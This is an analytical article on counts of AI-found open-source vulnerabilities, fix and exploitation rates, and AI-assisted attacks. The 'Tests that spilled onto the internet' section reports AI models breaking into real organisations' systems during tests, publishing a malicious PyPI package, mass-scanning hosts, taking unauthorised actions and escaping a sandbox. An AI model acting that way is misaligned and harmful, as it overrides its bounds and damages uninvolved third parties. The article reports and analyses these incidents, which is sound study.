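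If the true rate for critical findings were 56%, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that at most one of Echo's eight would survive, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Maintainers seem to rate flaws lower than the firms do, as MinIO did.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same tendency in September. Among the findings in the ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers, so the maintainers must have lowered the rating of at least 44% of Claude's high or critical findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so competes to some extent with AI developers' ratings, but Anthropic's own May figures also show that the model overrates severity.

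Maintainers' ratings also cover only a selected group of findings. A maintainer who fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory usually leaves no rating, and one who thinks a report is trivial may do nothing. If serious flaws are more likely to get advisories, maintainers would rate the full set of findings even lower than 51.3% suggests.

Any of these judges can be wrong. The firms may agree with Claude too often if their reviewers see its rating before choosing their own. Maintainers know their software best but, as curl's team admits, do not know how everyone uses it. Garrity pointed out in June that Anthropic does not publish the CVSS values behind the ratings in its ledger. Readers therefore can't tell whether two judges disagreed about a fact, such as which credential an attacker needs, or used different scales.

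Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview gave different severity rankings when testers reran the same prompt. Tenable sells conventional scanning tools and contrasts their consistency with the model's, but variation between runs is normal for language models. Anthropic's comparisons use the rating from Claude's first analysis, so having Claude rate the same findings again might remove some of the disagreements and create new ones.

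A severity rating will soon also affect how long a maintainer has to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes the details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published in November 2026, shortens Anthropic's limit from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for all others. The new limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, according to *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating unless there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high will normally gain 15 days, which gives overworked projects a small incentive to choose the lower rating.

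## What disclosure tallies count

Besides rating individual flaws, Anthropic publishes a count of all the flaws its models find in open-source software. The dashboard of 2 November 2026 lists 37,966 candidate findings, 6,009 that outside reviewers judged valid and 629 that maintainers have fixed. Someone could quote any of these as the number of vulnerabilities Claude has found, although there are about sixty times as many candidates as fixed flaws.

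The count covers only Anthropic's own scans. Anthropic separately counts the flaws found through Project Glasswing, in which it gives selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to check their own software.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's glossary defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced. No person has checked it yet. Anthropic may then pass it to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the fault, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic may instead send the finding straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they have asked for unchecked findings.

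The next table gives Anthropic's count at each stage. The shares come from dividing one count by another.

| Stage | Count | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | How much of the list the firms have checked |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed | How often the firms accept a finding as a real bug |
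| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid | How many confirmed bugs Anthropic has passed on |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports | How much of the checking falls to maintainers |
| All reports | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | How much of the list has reached maintainers |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports | How often maintainers have replied |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports | How often maintainers have fixed the bug |
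| CVEs and GitHub advisories | 733 | | |

Only the 94.2% and the 12.4% reflect the quality of the findings, and both need caveats. The 31.0% depends on which confirmed bugs Anthropic decides to send and when, so it isn't a rejection rate. An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer replied, perhaps to reject the report.

The last row has no useful share because it counts identifiers, not findings. Its total of 733 combines 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, and one flaw can have both. One FreeBSD finding has two CVEs, while three advisories for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP each list the same three findings. Maintainers can also get an identifier before they have a fix, so neither the 733 nor the 629 is a subset of the other.

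Of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic's headline describes as disclosed vulnerabilities, 3,225 went out without review. The dashboard labels that group as possibly containing false positives.

### What a valid finding includes

Anthropic calls the 94.2% its true positive rate. It counts a bug as a true positive if the firms consider it real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Anthropic says maintainers might decline to fix a bug because it falls outside the project's threat model or affects code that "isn't typically reachable". A bug therefore counts as a true positive even if no attacker could use it.

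Suppose a firm reviews 100 findings. Six are wrong, 12 repeat known bugs, 30 are real but outside the threat model, and 52 are new vulnerabilities that the maintainers want to fix. The true positive rate is 94%, and it would still be 94% if 80 findings were outside the threat model and only two were new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic uses the broad definition because it gets its counts from the firms and learns only later which bugs the maintainers intend to fix. It acknowledges that a firm may misjudge a finding, so it describes the figure as only "one proxy for impact".

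The true positive rate of OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that curl joined, depends on which findings count as true positives. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The true positive rate would be 99% under the dashboard's definition and 88% if only the findings that met the criteria counted. The two measures can differ much more for minor findings. In curl's November batch, 91% of the reports described real faults, but maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities.

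Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although patches take a long time to arrive. A patch is good evidence because it means a maintainer thought the bug was worth some work. But maintainers also fix ordinary bugs, as curl's do, and sometimes change code mainly to stop people reporting it. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a proposed change to OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The change would replace a standard function for joining pieces of text that, according to the proposal, attracted attention from code-analysis tools and CVE reporters. A developer on a security mailing list took this as an attempt to reduce the reports, which might not have made OpenSC any safer.

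### The candidates that no firm has reviewed

Applying the 94.2% rate to all 37,966 candidates would give almost 35,800 valid findings. But the firms review the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic's May estimate of serious flaws has the same weakness.

As of May, the firms had reviewed about 1,900 findings, according to Help Net Security, and the model had rated roughly 1,750 of them high or critical. The firms had reviewed 28% of all findings with those ratings and less than 1% of the other 16,817. About 94% of the 150 or so lesser findings they reviewed were valid, so there is no sign that minor findings are more often wrong. But 150 is a small sample, and it is unclear from the published counts why the firms chose those findings over more than 16,000 others.

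It is still possible to put limits on the total. Firms have not reviewed 31,590 of the November candidates. If they would accept a share r of these, the total number of valid findings is:

V = 6,009 + 31,590 × r

The total is 6,009 (15.8% of all candidates) if none of the unreviewed candidates is valid, about 21,800 if half are, and 37,599 (99.0%) if all are. Nothing on the dashboard would narrow this range much, and even the lower limit includes bugs that other people had already reported.

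The list of unreviewed candidates is also growing faster than the firms can review them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, gave totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later, the dashboard showed nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

The true positive rate has risen from 90.8% in May to 94.2%. Firms accepted 4,283 (95.7%) of the 4,476 findings they reviewed in between. Newer models may be producing better findings, but Anthropic may also have become better at choosing which ones to send for review, in which case the rate could rise even if the average candidate finding got worse.

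### Testing VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, who has followed Anthropic's figures since April, is much harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where he finds it hard to read the numbers as anything but damning. Of the 37,966 findings, he counts only 217 fixed, about 1,660 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. He adds that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes in the two months after early September, while findings grew by nearly 12,000.

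Garrity takes his counts of fixes, duplicates and withdrawals from Anthropic's ledger, which has 7,349 entries. Most entries show little more than a hash until the disclosure window closes, when Anthropic reveals the project and the type of bug. The ledger and the dashboard have always shown different numbers of fixes.

| Date | Fixed, in the ledger | Patched, on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2026 | 27 | 97 |
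| September 2026 | 202 | 421 |
| November 2026 | 217 | 629 |

A delay probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, which gives people time to install the patch. If the ledger marks a finding as fixed only when those details are published, recent patches will appear on the dashboard first.

But delay alone cannot explain the gap. Maintainers had patched 421 findings by early September, and the 45 days for the latest of those ended in October. If delay were the only cause, the ledger should have listed about 421 fixes in November, but it listed 217. Anthropic may have extended some disclosure windows, failed to update some entries, or changed some from "fixed" to "duplicate" when it cleaned up the list. Its glossary does not explain the difference. Garrity suspected in September that AI had helped to produce the ledger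 and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

The dashboard's 629 is the better estimate of how many findings maintainers have patched. Its total rose by 208 in the two months for which Garrity counts 15 fixes. Garrity also searched CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes, and found 442 CVEs that he could attribute to Anthropic. Some of these may come from work outside this programme, since the dashboard counts only 230, but they make it unlikely that maintainers have fixed only 217 of Anthropic's findings, as the ledger shows.

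Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, because maintainers cannot fix bugs that nobody has told them about. They have patched 12.4% of the findings they received, compared with the 0.6% that Garrity's figures imply.

According to Anthropic, a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity is therefore also mistaken when he treats the duplicates as proof that other people find and fix bugs that Anthropic has yet to report. Findings that repeat an outsider's known issue are listed as "withdrawn", along with findings that Anthropic retracted and entries that got a new hash after an edit. Garrity found better evidence for his point in September, when he discovered that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them.

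Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had already reported were duplicates and stopped counting them, so three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November. Some maintainers had therefore probably received reports of the same bug more than once. Duplicates make up nearly 23% of the ledger, far more than the 4.4% that Garrity gets by dividing them by all candidates. If the candidates are duplicated at the same rate as the ledger entries, more than 8,000 of the 37,966 are duplicates.

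Garrity also doubts that the true positive rate could rise while so many findings turned out to be duplicates or withdrawn. By definition, a duplicate of a real bug still counts as a true positive, which resolves most of this doubt.

### Slow patches and scarce reviewers

Even by the fairer figure, seven out of eight reports have no known fix. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix bugs without publishing an advisory, and maintainers were already overloaded. Several had said they were short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

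The first reason is weaker now, because all 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were more than five months old on 2 November. Even if all 629 patches fixed bugs from that group, only 39% of the group would have a known fix. The share is lower if any patch came from a later report, although removing duplicates from the 1,596 would raise it somewhat.

In May Anthropic also reported that high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only have included bugs that already had a patch, so it leaves out slower fixes that were still unfinished.

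There is better evidence that maintainers are overloaded. The share of reports they had replied to fell from 91% in late May to 71.5% in November. Part of the drop may come from reports that had only just arrived, but the share would also fall if reports were coming in faster than maintainers could read them.

Most candidates remain unchecked because there are too few reviewers, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its rate of disclosure. But firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Even if every duplicate and withdrawn entry came from the remaining 4,147, about 2,000 would be left. Some of those may already have had a fix, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them, so hiring more reviewers would not by itself clear the backlog.

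OSS Scanner avoids the wait by skipping human review. Projects that join get an initial scan and then periodic ones, and they receive the model's reports directly. Maintainers can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. Because nobody has checked the findings, a finding has no 90-day publication deadline unless Anthropic later validates it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) limits the service to established, important projects and recommends it only to teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

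This arrangement can suit a well-staffed team. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially useful because an engineer can verify them at once. A small project that joins, though, takes on work that Anthropic's firms would otherwise have done. The arrangement also makes totals harder to compare over time, since the number of reports may rise only because Anthropic has checked fewer of them.

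### Programmes that send fewer reports

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, took the opposite approach in a pilot called Codename MDASH. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out how to fix it, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

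A tally needs to define "fixed", because maintainers can repair a bug before they release the repair. People who install official releases were still exposed to at least 41 of the 55 repaired bugs, if their versions contained them. Anthropic's definitions are not quite consistent on this point. Its dashboard describes a patched finding as one with a released fix, while its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which may mean that it is in the source code but not yet in a release.

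The pilot's figures do not give a false-positive rate, because the companies may have dropped findings for being wrong, duplicate or too minor, and the published totals do not separate these reasons. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft also announced 16 CVEs from the same system without disclosing how many candidates it had started with. Microsoft did report that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a test driver, with no false alarms. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that developers leave by accident.

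FuzzingBrain, an AI system that came fourth in a bug-finding competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a much smaller tally. By February 2026 its developers had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36.

The developers check each crash before reporting it to make sure that their harness uses the library correctly. They say their false-positive rate is below 5%, which would mean at most three mistakes in 62 reports. Maintainers had not yet confirmed 19 of the reports, so the claim depends partly on the developers' own judgement.

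"Confirmed" also means only that maintainers acknowledged a real bug, although the headline describes all 62 as vulnerabilities. The list includes five memory leaks and six null pointer dereferences, which usually just crash the program. Two of the six entries for the printing system CUPS seem, from the names of the affected files or functions, to be faults in fuzzing harnesses, which are test code and can't be used to attack a printer.

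A tally from the security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases, with 1,357 marked "reported + confirmed", 213 with a fix awaiting approval and 466 with a merged fix. The last three numbers add up to 2,036, so each report probably appears only at its current stage. The 1,357 would then be all the reports without a proposed or merged fix, whether or not anyone had confirmed them, and 67% (1,357 of 2,036) would not be the share that maintainers had confirmed. The total also includes reports closed during triage.

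| Tally | Reports | Projects | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12.4% |
| GitHub and Microsoft, November 2026 | 99 | 6 | 55 | 55.6% |
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 | 26 | 36 | 58.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 70 | 466 | 22.9% |

The two programmes with the highest shares both checked every report before sending it, which probably helped. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot sent each project about 16 reports on average, compared with seven or eight from Anthropic, so a lower volume is not the whole reason for the high shares. The pilot's reports included advice on how to fix the bug, and its six projects had all received support from a GitHub security fund. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six, said just understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour, according to 商傳媒.

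None of these shares measures how good a model is at finding vulnerabilities. A developer can report only the bugs it is most certain of to raise the share that gets fixed, and GitHub and Microsoft discarded almost everything their model found. At two days per project, their method would also take one team 1,360 working days, or more than five years, to cover Anthropic's 680 projects.

### What a tally should state

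Readers first need to know whether a tally counts suspicions, crashes, reports, identifiers or distinct bugs. Only a count of distinct bugs gives the number of flaws. Merging duplicates before publishing the total would prevent later corrections like Anthropic's. The tally should also state the strongest test each finding passed, from a crash in a test harness to a working exploit against an ordinary installation.

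The publisher should then divide the reviewed findings into groups: new vulnerabilities, known vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, bugs outside the threat model, and mistakes. It should give the maintainers' verdicts alongside those of the reviewers it hired. With these numbers, readers could apply their own definition of a true positive.

The tally should include results from a random sample of the unreviewed candidates, which need not be large. If reviewers checked 400 of Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates, they could estimate the share that are valid to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The firms that review findings for Anthropic have already checked sixteen times that many.

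Fix rates are easiest to interpret when the publisher groups reports by the month it sent them. Suppose that maintainers fix half of all reports within 90 days. A publisher sends 100 reports, waits 90 days and sends another 300. The next day, maintainers have fixed 50 of the 400, a rate of 12.5%, although they are working at the same pace as before. Separate rates would be 50% for the first group and 0% so far for the second. For each group, the publisher could report how many bugs have a released fix, how many have a fix awaiting release, how many the maintainers declined and how many have had no answer.

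## Evidence from attacks and intrusions outside the laboratory

A count of disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't show whether anyone has used them to attack real users. By November 2026, VulnCheck had evidence of real attacks using two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Attackers are known to use very few vulnerabilities, so this figure is hard to interpret without the rate for vulnerabilities found in other ways.

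### How VulnCheck counts attacks

VulnCheck adds a CVE to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities when it finds evidence that someone has used the vulnerability in an attack. Some of this evidence comes from its "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it monitors for attacks, but most comes from other organisations. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to the list in the first half of the year, and that 79 different sources first reported them. An attack on a canary harms nobody, so "exploited in the wild" does not always mean that there was a victim.

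Garrity uses public records to compile a list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. For his July study, he combined it with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 CVEs on the combined list (1.3%). The affected products included Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel and the remote-access software BeyondTrust.

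This method depends on finders saying that they used AI. It misses researchers who don't mention it and most attackers, who have no reason to report what they find. The 1.3% therefore mainly describes flaws that people found with AI and reported so that they could be fixed. It does not measure how often attackers use AI to find flaws.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it too has a commercial interest in these results. But Garrity publishes his list of Anthropic's CVEs, which lets others check that part of the count.

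### The rate for all vulnerabilities

Poireault (2026) covered the July study for a trade magazine in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Poireault writes in the first sentence that attackers exploit AI-found flaws at the same rate as other flaws, although the headline makes AI-found flaws sound unusually harmless.

The study's overall rate of 1.4% is the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. This is not the share of new CVEs that attackers used, because some of the 495 were published earlier. According to the full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of them (30%) had been public for more than a year before there was any evidence of an attack.

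In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and about 422 of them (47.7%) had 2025 CVE numbers. BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* also gives the figure of 422 and puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at 1%.

Even this comparison is slightly unfair to AI-found flaws, since many exploited CVEs exist only because someone noticed an attack and traced it to a flaw. In 2025, attackers had used 28.93% of the newly exploited vulnerabilities, or about 256, on or before the day their CVEs were published. A flaw that Anthropic finds by scanning code will rarely enter the catalogue that way. If nearly all of the 256 had 2025 CVE numbers, removing them would leave about 166 exploited CVEs, or roughly 0.4% of all the year's CVEs.

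| CVEs counted | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 442 credited to Anthropic, by November 2026 | 2 | 0.45% |
| 1,061 attributed to AI-assisted discovery, by July 2026 | 14 | 1.3% |
| All CVEs, first half of 2026 (exploited flaws of any age) | 495 | 1.4% |
| CVEs from 2025 exploited during 2025 | 422 | About 1% |
| The same, without those exploited by publication day | About 166 | About 0.4% |

Two exploited flaws are also too few to estimate the exploitation rate precisely. If each of the 442 CVEs had a 1% chance of being exploited, four or five would be exploited on average, but there would still be about an 18% chance of seeing two or fewer. The data are consistent with any rate from about 0.05% to 1.6%, so they are not good evidence that attackers find Anthropic's discoveries less useful than other people's.

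Garrity concludes from the 14 cases that flaws found by AI are not inherently more likely to be exploited than others, but the cases also give no reason to think they are less likely.

### Why exploitable flaws go unused

Responsible disclosure is meant to keep the number of attacks low. A finder who reports a flaw privately gives the maintainers time to fix it before attackers learn about it. Attackers can still target people who haven't installed the fix, but they start later and have fewer targets. A fully exploitable flaw can therefore never hurt anyone because the finder reported it privately and the maintainers fixed it in time.

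Many of Anthropic's 442 CVEs are also very new. Garrity had counted only 126 in July, so about 70% were probably less than four months old in November. Of the 495 vulnerabilities in the July study, 304 had no evidence of exploitation until more than 31 days after publication. Some of Anthropic's CVEs may therefore join the list later, even if nobody finds an easier way to exploit them.

Other attacks go unnoticed. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that investigates attacks and follows the groups behind them. In a separate review, the team counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited as zero-days in 2025, but warned that it may have missed some. Different observers also see different attacks. Attackers used 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities against VulnCheck's canaries, but CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had only 12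 of those 61 on its own list of exploited vulnerabilities.

Missed attacks lower the observed exploitation rate for all vulnerabilities, so they affect the absolute numbers more than the comparison between AI-found flaws and the rest. They would bias the comparison only if attacks through AI-found flaws were harder to notice, which is possible for a bug deep inside a library that many products share.

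Attackers choose flaws that are worth the effort to exploit. Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for 163 of the 495 exploited vulnerabilities, and network edge devices such as firewalls for another 68. Rapid7, a security company, found that 62% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 needed no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier. A bug in a video decoder might let an attacker run code, but the attacker would have to get somebody to open a file, so an outdated website plugin is easier to exploit.

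Criminals have a further reason to prefer common software. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, says that criminals who extort money find it hard to keep using the same zero-day for long because they have to contact their victims. Their best option is to attack many targets quickly, which is impossible if only a few machines run the vulnerable software.

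### What the counts say about imminent harm

The counts are a poor measure of exploitability but are useful for testing predictions about attacks. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it warned that AI-assisted discovery could let attackers hijack systems, disrupt operations or steal data. If a shortage of known flaws had mainly held attackers back, exploitation should have risen sharply as more flaws were published.

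The number of CVEs grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities grew by only 10%. About 200 CVEs were exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in the corresponding periods of 2024 and 2025. Attackers already had more flaws than they could use, so the additional discoveries did not lead to a proportional increase in attacks.

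The median time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

Attackers also had weaker models than the ones that did best in the exploit trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers it describes used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models. The July figures are therefore good evidence that AI had not caused a large wave of attacks by June 2026, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if attackers had models as capable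 as Mythos.

### Tests that spilled onto the internet

Some evidence about more capable models comes from accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The tests required the model to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden secret. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

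Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account of three of the incidents, says that Claude used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. It got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. In one case, it read credentials from a debugging page that a company had left exposed and used SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a request to a website.

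The three incidents went as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, under a name that it expected the fictional company to install. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
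- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August.

Unlike the targets in exploit trials, these were live systems with whatever defences their owners had installed, and nobody had planted a flaw for Claude to find. The incidents are therefore direct evidence that some of the models' skill carries over to the real world. They also show that an attacker who is willing to hit anyone can avoid difficult targets. The research model needed only one weak system among 9,000, whereas in *ExploitGym* it would have had to exploit a particular bug in a particular program.

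But the incidents provide almost no evidence about the bugs in Anthropic's disclosure tally. Weak passwords do not get CVEs, and a model that can guess a password may still be unable to turn a memory error in FFmpeg into an attack. The number of incidents also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four, but most of those transcripts did not involve models trying to break into systems on the internet.

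The incidents also support the suspicion that many attacks go undetected. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

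An incident at OpenAI is more relevant to software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's July account, several OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test environment and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI relied on the isolation as a real defence, so the incident is strong evidence that models can sometimes find and use a flaw under real conditions. It does not show how often they would succeed, or what share of the flaws in a tally they could use this way.

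### Attackers who used AI to find or exploit flaws

Most of the malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted relied on familiar methods, including stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched devices. Anthropic says that none depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly let attackers work faster and against more victims. In November, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant described an AI framework used in attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the framework exploited flaws without human input, though patches for them were already available. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that attackers are using such frameworks to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

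Fewer known cases involve attackers using AI on flaws that nobody else knew about, and the attackers got further in some of these cases than in others.

In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. The developers had written an exception into the code based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. This flaw caused no memory error, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would have missed it.

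Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, citing the script's textbook style, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by discovering the flaw and alerting the developers. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably hindered them. The case shows that criminals could build a working exploit, but not that they harmed anyone with it.

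In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. One method used an undocumented race condition in the way WordPress reinstalls itself to create an administrator account without a password. In one session, the attacker used Claude to write and debug the exploit and to build a test environment for it. The exploit then worked on at least four real websites. Anthropic does not say whether Claude or the attacker discovered the flaw, so this case is firmer evidence of AI-assisted exploitation than of AI-assisted discovery.

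Attackers can also have trouble turning laboratory results into real intrusions. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had Claude search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product, but only in its own laboratory. It also built working exploits for several families of network and security appliances and tried to break into appliances of the same kinds at government organisations. Anthropic does not report that any of those attempts succeeded through a newly found flaw. Like an AI developer's count of candidate vulnerabilities, the group's count of possible zero-days does not show how many are exploitable in real systems.

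The clearest case of attackers' AI agents finding and using an unknown flaw involves MONAI Label, a server researchers use to label medical scans. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) summarises an investigation by Amazon. The attacker chose the targets and told the agents to get control of them, but left the methods to the agents. In September the agents found that the server did not check where it saved uploaded files, so an outsider could write files elsewhere on the machine.

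The agents were writing files to the server after about 11 minutes. They took over the machine only in a later session, when they planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then used the server's training feature to start a new Python process. This gave the attacker full control as root.

This attack met all the conditions that a crash in a test harness leaves untested. MONAI Label requires no login by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could upload a file. The attacker exploited the ordinary release and gained full control of a university's machine. But the result also depended on the university's server setup. If the service runs under a restricted account, the same flaw might let an attacker write files without gaining root access. The CVE's severity score is 9.8 in both cases.

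Amazon has confirmed the takeover of only one server. It believes the same attacker broke into a second university's network in the same way, but has not confirmed this. MONAI Label's maintainers added a fix to the source code on 19 October, but as of 21 November they had not published a release that included it.

Amazon could reconstruct the attack because the attacker had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. The panel contained the agents' instructions and a history of their runs. Without that mistake, investigators might have found the break-in but been unable to tell that AI agents had discovered the flaw.
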